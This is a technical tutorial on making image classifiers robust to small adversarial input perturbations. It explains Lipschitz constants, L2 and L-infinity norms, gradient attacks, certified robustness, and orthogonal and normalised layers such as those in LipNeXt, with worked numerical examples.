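# Lipschitz normalisation, stability training and gradient diversity as defences against small input perturbations

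## Small perturbations, sensitivity and guarantees

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a model's input, chosen to make the model answer wrongly, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. The change can be too faint to see in a photograph or too quiet to hear in a recording, yet still flip a classifier's decision or shift the boxes that an object detector draws. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the systematic study of the problem to two independent groups. Biggio and colleagues evaded support vector machines and neural networks with altered inputs in 2013, and Szegedy and colleagues found the same fragility in deep image classifiers in 2014. Researchers speak of attacks and defences, although the problem does not require an enemy. An attack in this sense is a search for the smallest disturbance that breaks a system, and ordinary noise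 would rarely produce that disturbance.

Three families of training methods try to make networks less sensitive to small changes in their input. Lipschitz normalisation rescales, parameterises or updates a network's layers to keep a known limit on how much they can amplify a change. Stability training adds a penalty to the training objective when an input and a slightly perturbed copy produce different outputs. Gradient diversity trains several models together so that their gradients differ and the change that most harms one model does less harm to the others. Anyone who applies or judges these methods has to distinguish a mathematical proof from a good test result, which requires a few definitions.

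### Scores, margins, gradients and Lipschitz constants

Much of this work uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, for its experiments. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a network receives 3,072 numbers, usually on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255. The network turns them into ten scores and predicts the class with the highest score. The *margin* is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. If "cat" scores 4.1 and "dog" is second with 3.6, the margin is 0.5, and a change to the picture that raises the "dog" score by more than 0.5 relative to the "cat" score changes the prediction.

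Before it produces class scores, the network computes an *embedding*, a vector of features. Image search and face recognition often skip the scores and compare embeddings by distance or angle. Embeddings are also sensitive to small perturbations. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a popular approach in computer vision uses the distance between network features to approximate how different two images look to a person. This approximation can't hold in general if the network assigns two images that nobody can tell apart to different classes.

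During training, an optimiser lowers the *loss*, a number that measures how badly the network's scores fit the correct label, using the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's weights. The *input gradient* is the derivative of the same loss with respect to the input values. It gives the direction in which a tiny change to the picture raises the loss fastest. Attacks take little compute because one backward pass through the network computes this gradient.

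An input gradient describes one point. The *Lipschitz constant* describes the whole function: it is the smallest number L for which

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\| \quad \text{for every pair of inputs } x, x'.$$

When L = 1 (a *1-Lipschitz* function), two outputs are never further apart than their inputs. The double bars stand for a norm, which is a way of measuring size. The L2 norm of a change is its Euclidean length, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single input value. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, label the constant with both the input norm and the output norm, because a function's constant depends on which norms are used. For a differentiable function with a single output, and L2 throughout, the constant equals the greatest length of the gradient at any point. The constant of two functions applied one after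 the other is at most the product of their constants, so multiplying the bounds for each layer gives a bound for the network.

When people call a classifier Lipschitz, they mean its scores. The predicted label cannot have a useful Lipschitz constant because it jumps at the boundary between two classes. Brau and colleagues note that every feed-forward network built from standard layers, except attention layers, is Lipschitz. But an ordinary network lacks a known and reasonably small constant. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid upper bound, but it is often so large that it is of little use.

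Judging a network's robustness requires both its margin and its Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. For a ResNet-56, which is unconstrained, the margin starts at 10.2 and falls to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network has a *certified radius* of about 0.24 at the same image, meaning its prediction provably stays the same within that distance. This radius is the margin divided by a multiple of the Lipschitz constant. The ResNet's large margin did not protect it, so a user who looked only at its confident scores would have drawn the wrong conclusion about its robustness.

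### A linear example

A model with no layers is the easiest place to see why such small changes work. For example, its score could be a weighted sum of the 3,072 input values, with some weights equal to 0.01 and the rest to −0.01. Each input value could then move by 8/255, about 0.031, which is hard to notice.

The change to each value then raises or lowers the score by 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.00031. Someone who knows the signs of the weights can raise every input with a positive weight and lower every input with a negative one. All 3,072 contributions are then positive, and the score rises by 3,072 × 0.00031, or about 0.96. If the changes instead have random signs, the contributions mostly cancel. A sum of n independent terms of equal size and random sign has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √n times the size of one term, here 55.4 × 0.00031, or about 0.017.

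The ratio between the two results is √3,072, or about 55. The two changes differ only in direction and have the same size in every norm (8/255 in L-infinity, 1.74 in L2). With a margin of 0.5, the chosen signs shift the output by almost twice the amount needed to overturn the prediction. Random signs would need a shift of about 29 standard deviations to overturn it, which is too rare to appear in testing.

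Goodfellow and colleagues gave the general form of this argument. If the weights have average size m and each of n inputs moves by ε, the score can move by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though each input still moves by only ε. In their experiment, a logistic regression (a linear classifier) separated handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error, but its error rose to 99% once each pixel could move by 0.25 in the worst direction. The change in score is slightly smaller for real images, because a pixel that is already black cannot get darker and attack programs clip the altered image to the valid range, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes.

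In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that the square root in the linear toy model also applies to nonlinear classifiers, such as deep networks, if the boundaries between pairs of classes are flat enough near the input. Let r be the L2 distance from an input to the nearest point where the label changes, and d the number of input values. For both linear classifiers and these nonlinear ones, a change in a random direction must have a length of about √d · r to flip the label, up to constants and with high probability. For ImageNet photographs, which are much larger than CIFAR-10 pictures, √d is about 400.

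Their theorem also covers partly random changes, where a subspace of m dimensions is chosen at random and a search finds the worst change inside it. The required length then drops to about √(d/m) · r. With m at 1% of d, that is only ten times the worst case, so the change may still be invisible. Fawzi and colleagues checked the formula on two small networks and two ImageNet networks, with 1,000 samples for each. The average ratio of measured to predicted length stayed between 1.00 and 1.10 for subspaces down to a hundredth of the full dimension. They did not measure the curvature that the theorem assumes is small, because it is hard to estimate in high dimensions. Instead, they inspected two-dimensional slices of the boundary, which is weaker evidence than the agreement between measured and predicted lengths.

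A network that passes tests with random noise of a given size can still fail on nearly every image under a deliberately chosen change fifty times smaller. The same cancellation limits the benefit of training on random noise. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network for handwritten digits with random noise on each pixel, and its error rate on adversarial examples was 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, compared with 89.4% for a network without any such training. Training on adversarial examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%, though under the same simple one-step attack used in training.

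The example also shows that the same score has different Lipschitz constants under different norms. The constant is the Euclidean length of the weight vector for L2 changes, 0.01 × √3,072 or about 0.55, and the sum of the absolute weights for L-infinity changes, 30.72. Multiplying each constant by the size of the perturbation in the matching norm gives 0.96 in both cases (0.55 × 1.74 and 30.72 × 8/255). A claim that a network "has a Lipschitz constant of 1" is therefore incomplete without the norm.

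### Stating a requirement

To be usable, a requirement that a model be "robust to small perturbations" must also specify the norm and radius of the perturbation, how it arises, and which output must not change.

The choice of norm should depend on the kind of perturbation the model needs to withstand. The L-infinity norm suits a faint change spread over the whole image, while the L2 norm suits a change that is limited in total but may be concentrated in a few places. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, define the set of allowed changes before any training, then seek a model that withstands all of them. They chose the L-infinity norm and left better notions of visual similarity to later work.

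The *perturbation radius*, written ε, is the largest change that the defence is meant to withstand. Accuracy under attack falls steeply as ε grows, so an accuracy figure can be interpreted only alongside its radius. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports CIFAR-10 accuracies under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, for networks of the same design trained on perturbations from a multi-step search. The accuracy was 46.95% at an L-infinity radius of 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255.

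Perturbation sizes have sensible lower and upper limits. An 8-bit image cannot store differences smaller than 1/255, so a classifier should not react to them. Mądry and colleagues observe that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could tell the pictures apart. They mention a published claim of 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.7, which was based on a single one-step attack.

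Units also cause mistakes. Mądry and colleagues write their CIFAR-10 radius as 8 because they count pixel values from 0 to 255. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.1 on images they had first rescaled to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. Readers can interpret a radius only if they know the pixel scale and whether the radius applies before or after such rescaling.

Whether the change is random or found by a search matters more than any of this, as the factor of 55 shows. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) defines one quantity for the smallest change that flips the label and another for uniform random noise. If the change may come from a search, the requirement should also specify what the searcher knows. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, a seven-step search on the defended network itself left 50.0% of CIFAR-10 predictions correct. Running the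 same search on an independently trained copy and then *transferring* the perturbed images to the defended network left 64.2% correct.

The stability requirement also depends on how the output is used. For a classifier, the predicted class must not change. For a search engine, the order of the results must stay the same, at least near the top, and two results with nearly equal scores can swap places under a perturbation that changes no predicted class. If other software uses the embedding, the requirement must limit the distance or angle by which the embedding can move. A defence that meets one of these requirements may not meet the others.

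A complete requirement might be that the predicted class stays the same when each colour value changes by at most 2/255, on a scale from 0 to 1, even if someone with full access to the weights searches for changes that would alter it.

### Converting between L2 and L-infinity

Published results come with different norms, and readers like to compare them. For a change δ to an input with d values,

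$$\|\delta\|_\infty \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty .$$

The left side is an equality when only one value changes, and the right side is an equality when all values change by the same amount. For CIFAR-10, √d is 55.4, so an L-infinity change of 8/255 can have an L2 length of 55.4 × 8/255, or 1.74. An L2 ball of radius 36/255 contains all L-infinity changes only up to a size of about 0.65/255 (36/55.4 ≈ 0.65), which is less than one brightness step. The ball also contains some larger L-infinity changes, because a single colour value can change by the full 36/255 if the others stay fixed.

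| Stated radius (CIFAR-10, values from 0 to 1) | Furthest that one value can move | Greatest L2 length | Covers all L-infinity changes up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity 2/255 | 2/255 | 0.43 | 2/255 |
| L-infinity 8/255 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 8/255 |
| L2 36/255 | 36/255 | 0.14 | 0.65/255 |
| L2 108/255 | 108/255 | 0.42 | 1.95/255 |
| L2 0.5 | 127.5/255 | 0.50 | 2.3/255 |

An L2 guarantee for CIFAR-10 images needs a radius of at least 1.74 to cover every L-infinity change of up to 8/255. Papers on Lipschitz networks for this dataset usually report results at much smaller radii. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) considers only L2 and reports results at 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. Its comparison lists AOL Large, an earlier Lipschitz network, with 71.6% accuracy on unaltered images and certified accuracies of 64.0%, 56.4% and 49.0% at the three radii.

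*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the public leaderboard RobustBench. The most robust model in RobustBench's L-infinity list for CIFAR-10 classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, and 75.28% under AutoAttack at 8/255. This 75.28% cannot be ranked against the 64.0%, which is proven for changes with an L2 length of at most 0.14, while the 75.28% comes from a test with changes up to 1.74 long. Neither set of changes contains the other, and a test is weaker evidence than a proof.

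Even within the leaderboard, the norm makes a large difference. Bunzel reports a mean accuracy under attack of 53.44% for the 98 CIFAR-10 models in the L-infinity list at 8/255, and 76.36% for the 20 models in the L2 list at 0.5. He calls the L2 setting the weaker threat, which fits the linear example, where an L2 change of 0.5 can move the score by at most 0.28 and an L-infinity change of 8/255 can move it by up to 0.96. The models in the L2 list may therefore be no better defended than those in the L-infinity list.

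### Attacks, certificates and the gap between them

The standard way to look for a harmful change is *projected gradient descent*. The attacker picks a random starting point within the allowed radius of the original input and computes the input gradient there. For an L-infinity radius, each input value then moves by a small fixed step α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. The sign is all that counts, since under this norm every value may use its full allowance, just as in the linear example. If the result lies outside the allowed set, the attacker projects it back to the nearest allowed point, which for L-infinity means clipping each value to within ε of its original. Then the procedure repeats from the new point:

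$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathrm{loss}(x^{t}, y))\big),$$

where y is the correct label and Π the projection. A single step of size ε from the original input, without the random start, is the *fast gradient sign method* of Goodfellow and colleagues.

Running the attack for more steps finds more failures. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against this attack at 8/255 and tested it with steps of 2/255. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, 56.1% after the one-step method, 50.0% after seven steps and 45.8% after twenty. Testing with only the one-step method would have overstated its robustness by at least ten percentage points. They also restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is fair evidence that these searches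 reach similar losses, but, as they acknowledge, there could still be an isolated worse point that gradients don't lead to. In some defended networks, *obfuscated gradients* also mislead the search, so it misses harmful changes.

A test under attack measures *empirical robust accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the attacks tried. A successful attack proves that the model fails on that input, but when an attack fails, another might still succeed. The figure is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and better attacks can only lower it. Brau and colleagues describe a history in which defences repeatedly held up against known attacks until a stronger or better-tuned one appeared.

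Certification works from the other side. A classifier is *robust* at an input, for a given norm and radius, if no allowed change alters its prediction. A *certificate* is a radius, computed on the actual model, for which this provably holds. *Certified accuracy* is then the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least ε. It is a lower bound, because a model may well be robust at an input where the proof method is too weak to show it. For one model, one norm and one radius, the order is always

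certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both certified accuracy and accuracy under attack for CIFAR-10, at L-infinity radii of 2/255 and 8/255. True robust accuracy lies between the two figures, so a small gap leaves little uncertainty about it. A wide gap can mean a weak proof method or a weak attack, and readers can't tell which from the two figures alone.

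A classifier can be robust without being certifiable, and vice versa. Brau and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier, which is always certifiable because a simple formula gives the distance to its boundary. If its margins are small, though, the certificates cover only tiny perturbations. A heavily trained deep network may be hard to fool in practice but offer no way to prove it. Exact checking from outside is possible in principle, but for networks with ReLU activations (which replace negative values with zero) the problem is NP-complete, so it is impractical for networks large enough to be interesting.

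Even a perfect certificate proves only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign and the certified radius is large, the proof guarantees that it will make the same mistake on every altered image within that radius. Certified accuracy accounts for this on a test set, where the labels are known, by counting only correct predictions. New inputs in deployment have no labels, so a large certified radius is no reason to believe the prediction.

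The three families of defences differ in what they hold down, and only one of them gives a deterministic proof by construction.

| Family | Quantity it holds down | Does that yield a proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz normalisation | The factor by which layers can amplify a change, in a stated norm | Yes, for each input whose margin is large enough for the radius |
| Stability training | The distance between the outputs for an input and for a perturbed copy | Not by itself; a majority vote over many noisy copies adds a guarantee that holds with high probability |
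| Gradient diversity | The extent to which the input gradients of several models point the same way | No; the evidence is accuracy under the attacks tried |

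## Normalising layers so that they do not amplify perturbations in the L2 norm

The exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is hard to compute, but the constant of a single layer is usually easy to find. Lipschitz normalisation therefore bounds each layer's constant separately and uses these bounds to derive one for the whole network. For an L2 guarantee, the bounds use the L2 norm both at the input and between layers.

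### The product rule

The product rule, which multiplies the layers' constants to bound the network's, follows from applying the definition of a Lipschitz constant to one layer at a time. Let f be the first layer, with constant L₁, and g the layer after it, with constant L₂. For any two inputs x and x′,

$$\|g(f(x)) - g(f(x'))\| \;\le\; L_2\,\|f(x) - f(x')\| \;\le\; L_2 L_1\,\|x - x'\|.$$

Each further layer adds one more factor.

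A dense layer computes Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a fixed vector. The b cancels in the difference between two outputs, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart and has a constant of 1. For a chain of dense layers and ReLUs, the bound on the network's constant is therefore the product of the spectral norms.

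For two branches that are added together, Luo and colleagues prove that the constant of the sum is at most the sum of the branches' constants. A residual block adds its input to the output of some layers g, so its bound is 1 plus the constant of g. Even if every g is 1-Lipschitz, the bound for 32 such blocks is 2³², or about 4.3 billion. Averaging the two branches instead of adding them lowers the bound to 1.

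The product rule gives loose bounds because it assumes that every layer stretches the same change by its maximum. For example, one layer might double the first coordinate and halve the second, and the next might halve the first and double the second. Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the bound is 4, but together they return the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. In an ordinary network, the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most. ReLU widens the gap between the bound and the true constant by switching off some of the units included in the bound.

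The layer-by-layer bound on the Lipschitz constant can be loose even in tiny problems. *ExLipBaB* (2026), which presents a method for computing exact Lipschitz constants, describes networks trained without any constraint, from 20 random starting points, to reproduce the absolute value function |x|. Most of the ReLU networks had a true constant very close to 1, but the layer-by-layer bound was almost 200% too high on average.

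Orthogonal layers avoid the misalignment. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I, where I is the identity matrix. Then ‖Wx‖² = xᵀWᵀWx = ‖x‖², so W preserves the length of every vector, whatever its direction. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the bound of 1 is exact for the linear part of the network. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs can't preserve every length, but Luo and colleagues show that it still has a constant of 1 if WWᵀ = I. Such a layer preserves the length of vectors in the row space of W and maps vectors orthogonal to that space to zero.

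Orthogonality also helps training. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by Wᵀ at each layer, and Li, Haque and colleagues point out in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019) that a square orthogonal layer preserves the gradient's length too. If each of 32 layers instead shrank the gradient by 10%, only 3.4% of its length would remain at the first layer.

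### Power iteration and its error

*Power iteration* is the usual way to estimate a spectral norm. It starts from a vector v of length 1, multiplies it by W and records the length of the result as the estimate. It then multiplies the result by Wᵀ, rescales it to length 1 and starts the next round from there. Every round turns v further towards the direction that W stretches most. For the matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

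and the starting vector (1, 0), the first four rounds are:

| Round | v | Wv | Estimate (length of Wv) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 |
| 2 | (0.894, 0.447) | (2.236, 0.447) | 2.2804 |
| 3 | (0.857, 0.514) | (2.229, 0.514) | 2.2881 |
| 4 | (0.852, 0.524) | (2.227, 0.524) | 2.2882 |

The exact value is √(3 + √5), or 2.2882. Every estimate is the stretch of one particular vector, and the spectral norm is the largest stretch of any vector, so the estimate can't be too high. An estimate that is too low is unsafe, because dividing W by it leaves the layer with a gain above 1. If a program stops after round 2 and divides W by 2.280, the layer still amplifies some changes by 2.2882/2.2804, or 1.0035. Over 32 such layers, the product bound is 1.0035³², about 12% above the 1 that the user expects. Stopping after round 1 leaves a gain of 1.144 per layer and a product bound of about 74.

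Power iteration can also underestimate the norm because of its starting vector. For a matrix that keeps the first coordinate and doubles the second, it returns 1 at every round if it starts from (1, 0), although the norm is 2. A random start avoids this almost surely. During training, programs usually keep v from one update to the next. Because the weights change only slightly, one or two rounds per update are then enough. The program should run many more rounds before anyone relies on a certificate.

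A safer alternative is to approach the norm from above with Gram iteration, which Brau and colleagues recommend and which works on the matrix instead of a vector. The method relies on the fact that the spectral norm of WᵀW is the square of the spectral norm of W, and that a matrix's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is never below its spectral norm. For the same W, the Frobenius norm is 2.449, the square root of the Frobenius norm of WᵀW is 2.300, and the fourth root of the Frobenius norm of (WᵀW)² is 2.2884. Each is an upper bound on the spectral norm of W, so a program can stop at any of them and divide W by it to get a spectral norm of at most 1.

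### Penalising departures from orthogonality

The loosest way to control the layers is to make orthogonality one goal of training among others. Cissé, Bojanowski and colleagues did this in *Parseval Networks* (2017), adding a penalty for every weight matrix:

$$R(W) = \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\|W^\top W - I\|^2 .$$

The penalty is zero only if WᵀW = I, and β sets its strength. They considered keeping the weights exactly orthogonal after each update but judged the known methods computationally prohibitive. Running the penalty to convergence after each update would also be expensive, and could carry the weights far from where the main update had put them. They settled for an approximate step, which *Laplacian Networks* (2018) gives as

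$$W \leftarrow (1+\beta)\,W - \beta\, W W^\top W .$$

This step replaces each singular value s with (1 + β)s − βs³, which leaves s = 1 unchanged. Brau and colleagues note that with β = ½ it is Björck orthogonalisation, a known procedure for finding the nearest orthogonal matrix. The procedure needs a starting matrix whose singular values are not too large. The example matrix's largest singular value, 2.288, would become −2.56, which is further from 1 in absolute value. Dividing the matrix by its spectral norm first makes the two singular values 1 and 0.382. The larger then stays at 1, and the smaller rises through 0.545, 0.737, 0.905 and 0.987 to 0.9997 in five steps.

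The step requires two matrix multiplications per layer at each update, and less computation if it uses only part of the matrix. *Laplacian Networks* reports that the original method used 30% of the matrix, but applied the step to the whole matrix in its own smaller network. Where two branches meet, that implementation averaged them with weights of 0.5 to limit the Lipschitz constant of the sum.

A penalty alone does not provide a guarantee. It encourages orthogonal weights, but the classification loss may still leave some singular values above 1. If each of 32 layers ended training with a spectral norm of 1.02, the product would be 1.88. Anyone who wants a certificate has to measure the final norms and use their product.

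### Dividing by the spectral norm

Spectral normalisation, which Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces W with W/‖W‖ every time the network uses it. The optimiser can change W freely, and the division sets the layer's Lipschitz constant to exactly 1 as long as the norm is accurate. A few rounds of power iteration estimate the norm using only matrix-vector products, so the method adds little computation.

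The division scales all singular values by the same factor. In the example they become 1 and 0.382, so a change or a gradient along the weaker direction loses more than 60% of its length in one layer. A stack of such layers is provably 1-Lipschitz, but its true Lipschitz constant can be far below 1. Its margins then shrink too, so the certificates cover smaller perturbations than they could.

LiResNet, an earlier certified network, estimates the Lipschitz constant of each block by power iteration and penalises the product of the estimates in the loss. Hu and colleagues tried to train it on ImageNet in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that speeds up training, but occasional numeric overflow forced them to return to 32-bit numbers.

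### Layers that satisfy the limit for every parameter value

In a *parameterised* layer, the optimiser adjusts a free matrix θ, and a fixed formula turns θ into a layer that is 1-Lipschitz for any θ. Training therefore needs no penalty or later correction to enforce the constraint. The table lists five such layers for dense inputs, following Brau and colleagues. A stands for θ − θᵀ and σ for ReLU. D is a diagonal matrix whose i-th diagonal entry is the sum of the absolute values in row i of θᵀθ.

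| Layer | Output for input x | Main extra cost | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley transform | $(I-A)(I+A)^{-1}x + b$ | A matrix inverse | Exactly 1 (orthogonal) |
| Matrix exponential | $\exp(A)\,x + b$ | Several matrix products | 1, apart from the terms of the series left out |
| AOL | $\theta D^{-1/2}x + b$ | One matrix product | At most 1 |
| CPL | $x - \frac{2}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}\,\theta^\top\sigma(\theta x + b)$ | Power iteration for ‖θ‖ | At most 1, if ‖θ‖ is accurate |
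| SLL | $x - 2\theta D^{-1}\sigma(\theta^\top x + b)$ | One matrix product | At most 1 |

The Cayley transform and the matrix exponential both rely on A being skew-symmetric, meaning Aᵀ = −A. The exponential is the series I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …. Its transpose, exp(−A), is also its inverse, so the matrix is orthogonal. In two dimensions, if the off-diagonal entries of A are a and −a, the exponential rotates the plane by the angle a. The Cayley transform rotates it by twice the arctangent of a, which approaches a half-turn but never reaches it. Luo and colleagues give the general rule that the Cayley transform cannot produce any orthogonal matrix that reverses some vector. The exponential can produce half-turns, but neither formula can produce a mirror reflection.

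AOL, short for almost-orthogonal Lipschitz layer, needs no inverse and no iteration. Write G for θᵀθ and y for D^(−1/2)x. Since yᵢyⱼ is at most half of yᵢ² + yⱼ²,

$$\|\theta y\|^2 = \sum_{i,j} G_{ij}\, y_i y_j \;\le\; \sum_i \Big(\sum_j |G_{ij}|\Big)\, y_i^2 = \|x\|^2 .$$

If θ is the example matrix, the row sums of θᵀθ are 6 and 4, so AOL divides the first column of θ by √6 and the second by 2. The resulting singular values are 1 and 0.408. If the columns of θ are perpendicular, the off-diagonal entries of θᵀθ are zero and AOL returns an orthogonal matrix. For other matrices, the largest singular value can end up strictly below 1. Hu and colleagues report that AOL, CPL and SLL layers are close to orthogonal by the end of training, even when they start far from it.

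CPL and SLL are residual layers, and the rule for sums would give CPL a constant of 1 + 2 = 3. A direct calculation does much better. When the input changes by δ, the change after ReLU equals Sθδ, where S is a diagonal matrix with entries between 0 and 1. The output therefore changes by

$$\Big(I - \tfrac{2}{\|\theta\|^2}\,\theta^\top S\,\theta\Big)\,\delta .$$

The matrix θᵀSθ/‖θ‖² is symmetric with eigenvalues between 0 and 1, so the eigenvalues of the whole bracket lie between −1 and 1, and the layer cannot amplify a perturbation. CPL is, however, sensitive to a poor estimate of ‖θ‖. An estimate that is too low by a factor of 1.0035 permits a gain of 1.014 per layer, or about 55% over 32 layers, compared with 12% for plain division. SLL replaces the norm with the diagonal matrix D from AOL, which avoids this problem.

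During training, every forward pass evaluates all of these formulas in each layer, and every backward pass differentiates through them. After training, one can compute the dense AOL, Cayley and exponential matrices once and store them, so that predictions take no more computation than in an ordinary network.

### Convolutions

Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, which slide a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image. A kernel of width k with c input channels and c output channels holds c × c × k × k numbers. The spectral norm of the convolution generally differs from that of the kernel rearranged as a matrix with c rows and ck² columns, so dividing by the matrix's norm, though simpler, does not normalise the layer correctly. The matrix maps a single k × k patch to a single output position, whereas the convolution uses every pixel in up to k² overlapping patches.

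A 3 × 3 kernel for one channel, with all nine weights equal to 1/3, shows the size of the error. Reshaped into a matrix, it is a single row with norm √(9 × 1/9) = 1, so dividing by that norm leaves it unchanged. But when the kernel is applied to an image of uniform brightness, it multiplies the input by 9 × 1/3 = 3. Ten such layers could amplify a change by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, while the product of the reshaped norms remains 1.

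For a k × k kernel, each pixel occurs in at most k² patches, so the norm of the convolution is at most k times the norm of the reshaped matrix. Dividing the kernel by this bound ensures that the layer does not amplify perturbations, but it is often stricter than necessary. The Parseval implementation in *Laplacian Networks* divides kernels by √(2k + 1) instead. For a 3 × 3 kernel this is 2.65, less than the 3 that the uniform kernel needs, so a layer with that kernel can still amplify perturbations by a factor of up to 1.13.

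Two methods give the exact spectral norm of the convolution. The first is power iteration on the convolution itself, alternating it with its transpose over whole images, though stopping early introduces the same error as before. The second uses the discrete Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves of different frequencies. If the convolution wraps around at the image's edges, it acts on each frequency separately and multiplies the channels there by a c × c matrix. The largest spectral norm among these matrices is the norm of the convolution. The uniform image is the wave of frequency zero, where the kernel of thirds gives the factor 3.

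Parameterised layers can use the same decomposition. The Cayley layer for convolutions applies its formula to the matrix at every frequency, which requires a Fourier transform and its inverse in each layer, even during prediction. Hu and colleagues add that the complex numbers involved keep BRONet, a network of this kind, from making full use of fast low-precision hardware. The exponential version, SOC, avoids the Fourier transform by applying a truncated series of convolutions to each input. The result can't be computed in advance, and each term kept for accuracy slows every prediction. AOL has a direct version for kernels that needs neither a Fourier transform nor a series.

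### Updating weights along the orthogonal matrices

The strictest approach starts with orthogonal weights and changes the optimiser so that they never leave the set of orthogonal matrices, which mathematicians call a manifold. An ordinary gradient step would leave it at once. Write ∇ for the derivative of the loss with respect to W. The optimiser first removes the part of ∇ that points off the manifold,

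$$g = \nabla - W\,\tfrac{1}{2}\big(W^\top\nabla + \nabla^\top W\big),$$

and then moves by multiplication instead of addition, with step size α:

$$W \leftarrow W \exp(-\alpha\, W^\top g).$$

The matrix Wᵀg is skew-symmetric, so its exponential is orthogonal, and so is the product of W and that exponential. The layer is therefore exactly 1-Lipschitz after every update, and the network contains no orthogonalisation formula to evaluate or differentiate.

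Computing the matrix exponential had made this too slow for large networks. Hu and colleagues made it practical in LipNeXt by observing that large networks train with small steps, for which the first few terms of the exponential's series suffice. Their optimiser chooses how many terms to use from the Frobenius norm of the update matrix A. It uses I + A + A²/2 when the norm is below 0.05, adds the cubic term up to 0.25 and the fourth-order term up to 1, and computes the full exponential only for larger updates. The extra work is at most five matrix multiplications per update.

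Shortening the series introduces a small error. For I + A + A²/2, the product of the transpose and the matrix is I + A⁴/4 instead of I, so the error can only stretch vectors. With A at the threshold of 0.05, one update can raise a singular value by at most about 2 parts in 10 million. Ten thousand updates in the same direction would add up to 0.2% per layer. To stop this drift, Hu and colleagues replace each weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every epoch (one pass through the training data). They compute the singular value decomposition W = UΣVᵀ and keep only UVᵀ. The decomposition takes a lot of computation but runs only once per epoch.

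Brau and colleagues know of no such update for convolution kernels, so LipNeXt does not use these kernels. It shifts some channels one pixel left, right, up or down, wrapping around at the edges, and leaves the rest in place. This preserves length because it only permutes the pixels. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on one channel with wrap-around edges preserves all lengths only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. They chose shifts because, apart from a change of sign, no other convolution of this kind preserves length. The theorem holds only if the kernel is small compared with the image. For example, on a ring of four values, the kernel (½, ½, ½, −½) also preserves every length.

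A LipNeXt block computes

$$Z = \sigma\big(M R^\top\, \mathcal{S}(R(X + p)) + b\big),$$

where X is the block's input, p a learned pattern that marks positions in the image, 𝒮 the shift, and R and M orthogonal matrices that mix the channels. Without R, the same channels would move in every block. Adding p or b does not affect the difference between two inputs, and σ here takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the others alone. Every step is 1-Lipschitz, and so is the final pooling, which replaces each channel with the length of its vector of pixel values.

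With these savings, a LipNeXt with one billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per epoch to train on ImageNet, compared with 10.5 minutes for a BRONet with 86 million parameters, both on one machine with eight H100 processors. LipNeXt also trains in bfloat16, so its guarantee depends on rounding errors as well as on the mathematics.

### Batch normalisation

Many image networks contain another layer that can cancel all of this work. Batch normalisation rescales each channel to a standard spread. During training it uses the mean and variance of the current batch of images, and for predictions it uses fixed averages collected during training. A prediction therefore passes through

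$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{v + \epsilon_0}} + b,$$

where μ and v are the stored mean and variance of the channel, γ and b are learned, and ε₀ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The Lipschitz constant of this layer is the largest value of |γ|/√(v + ε₀) over the channels. A channel with a standard deviation of 0.1 and γ = 1 has a gain of 10.

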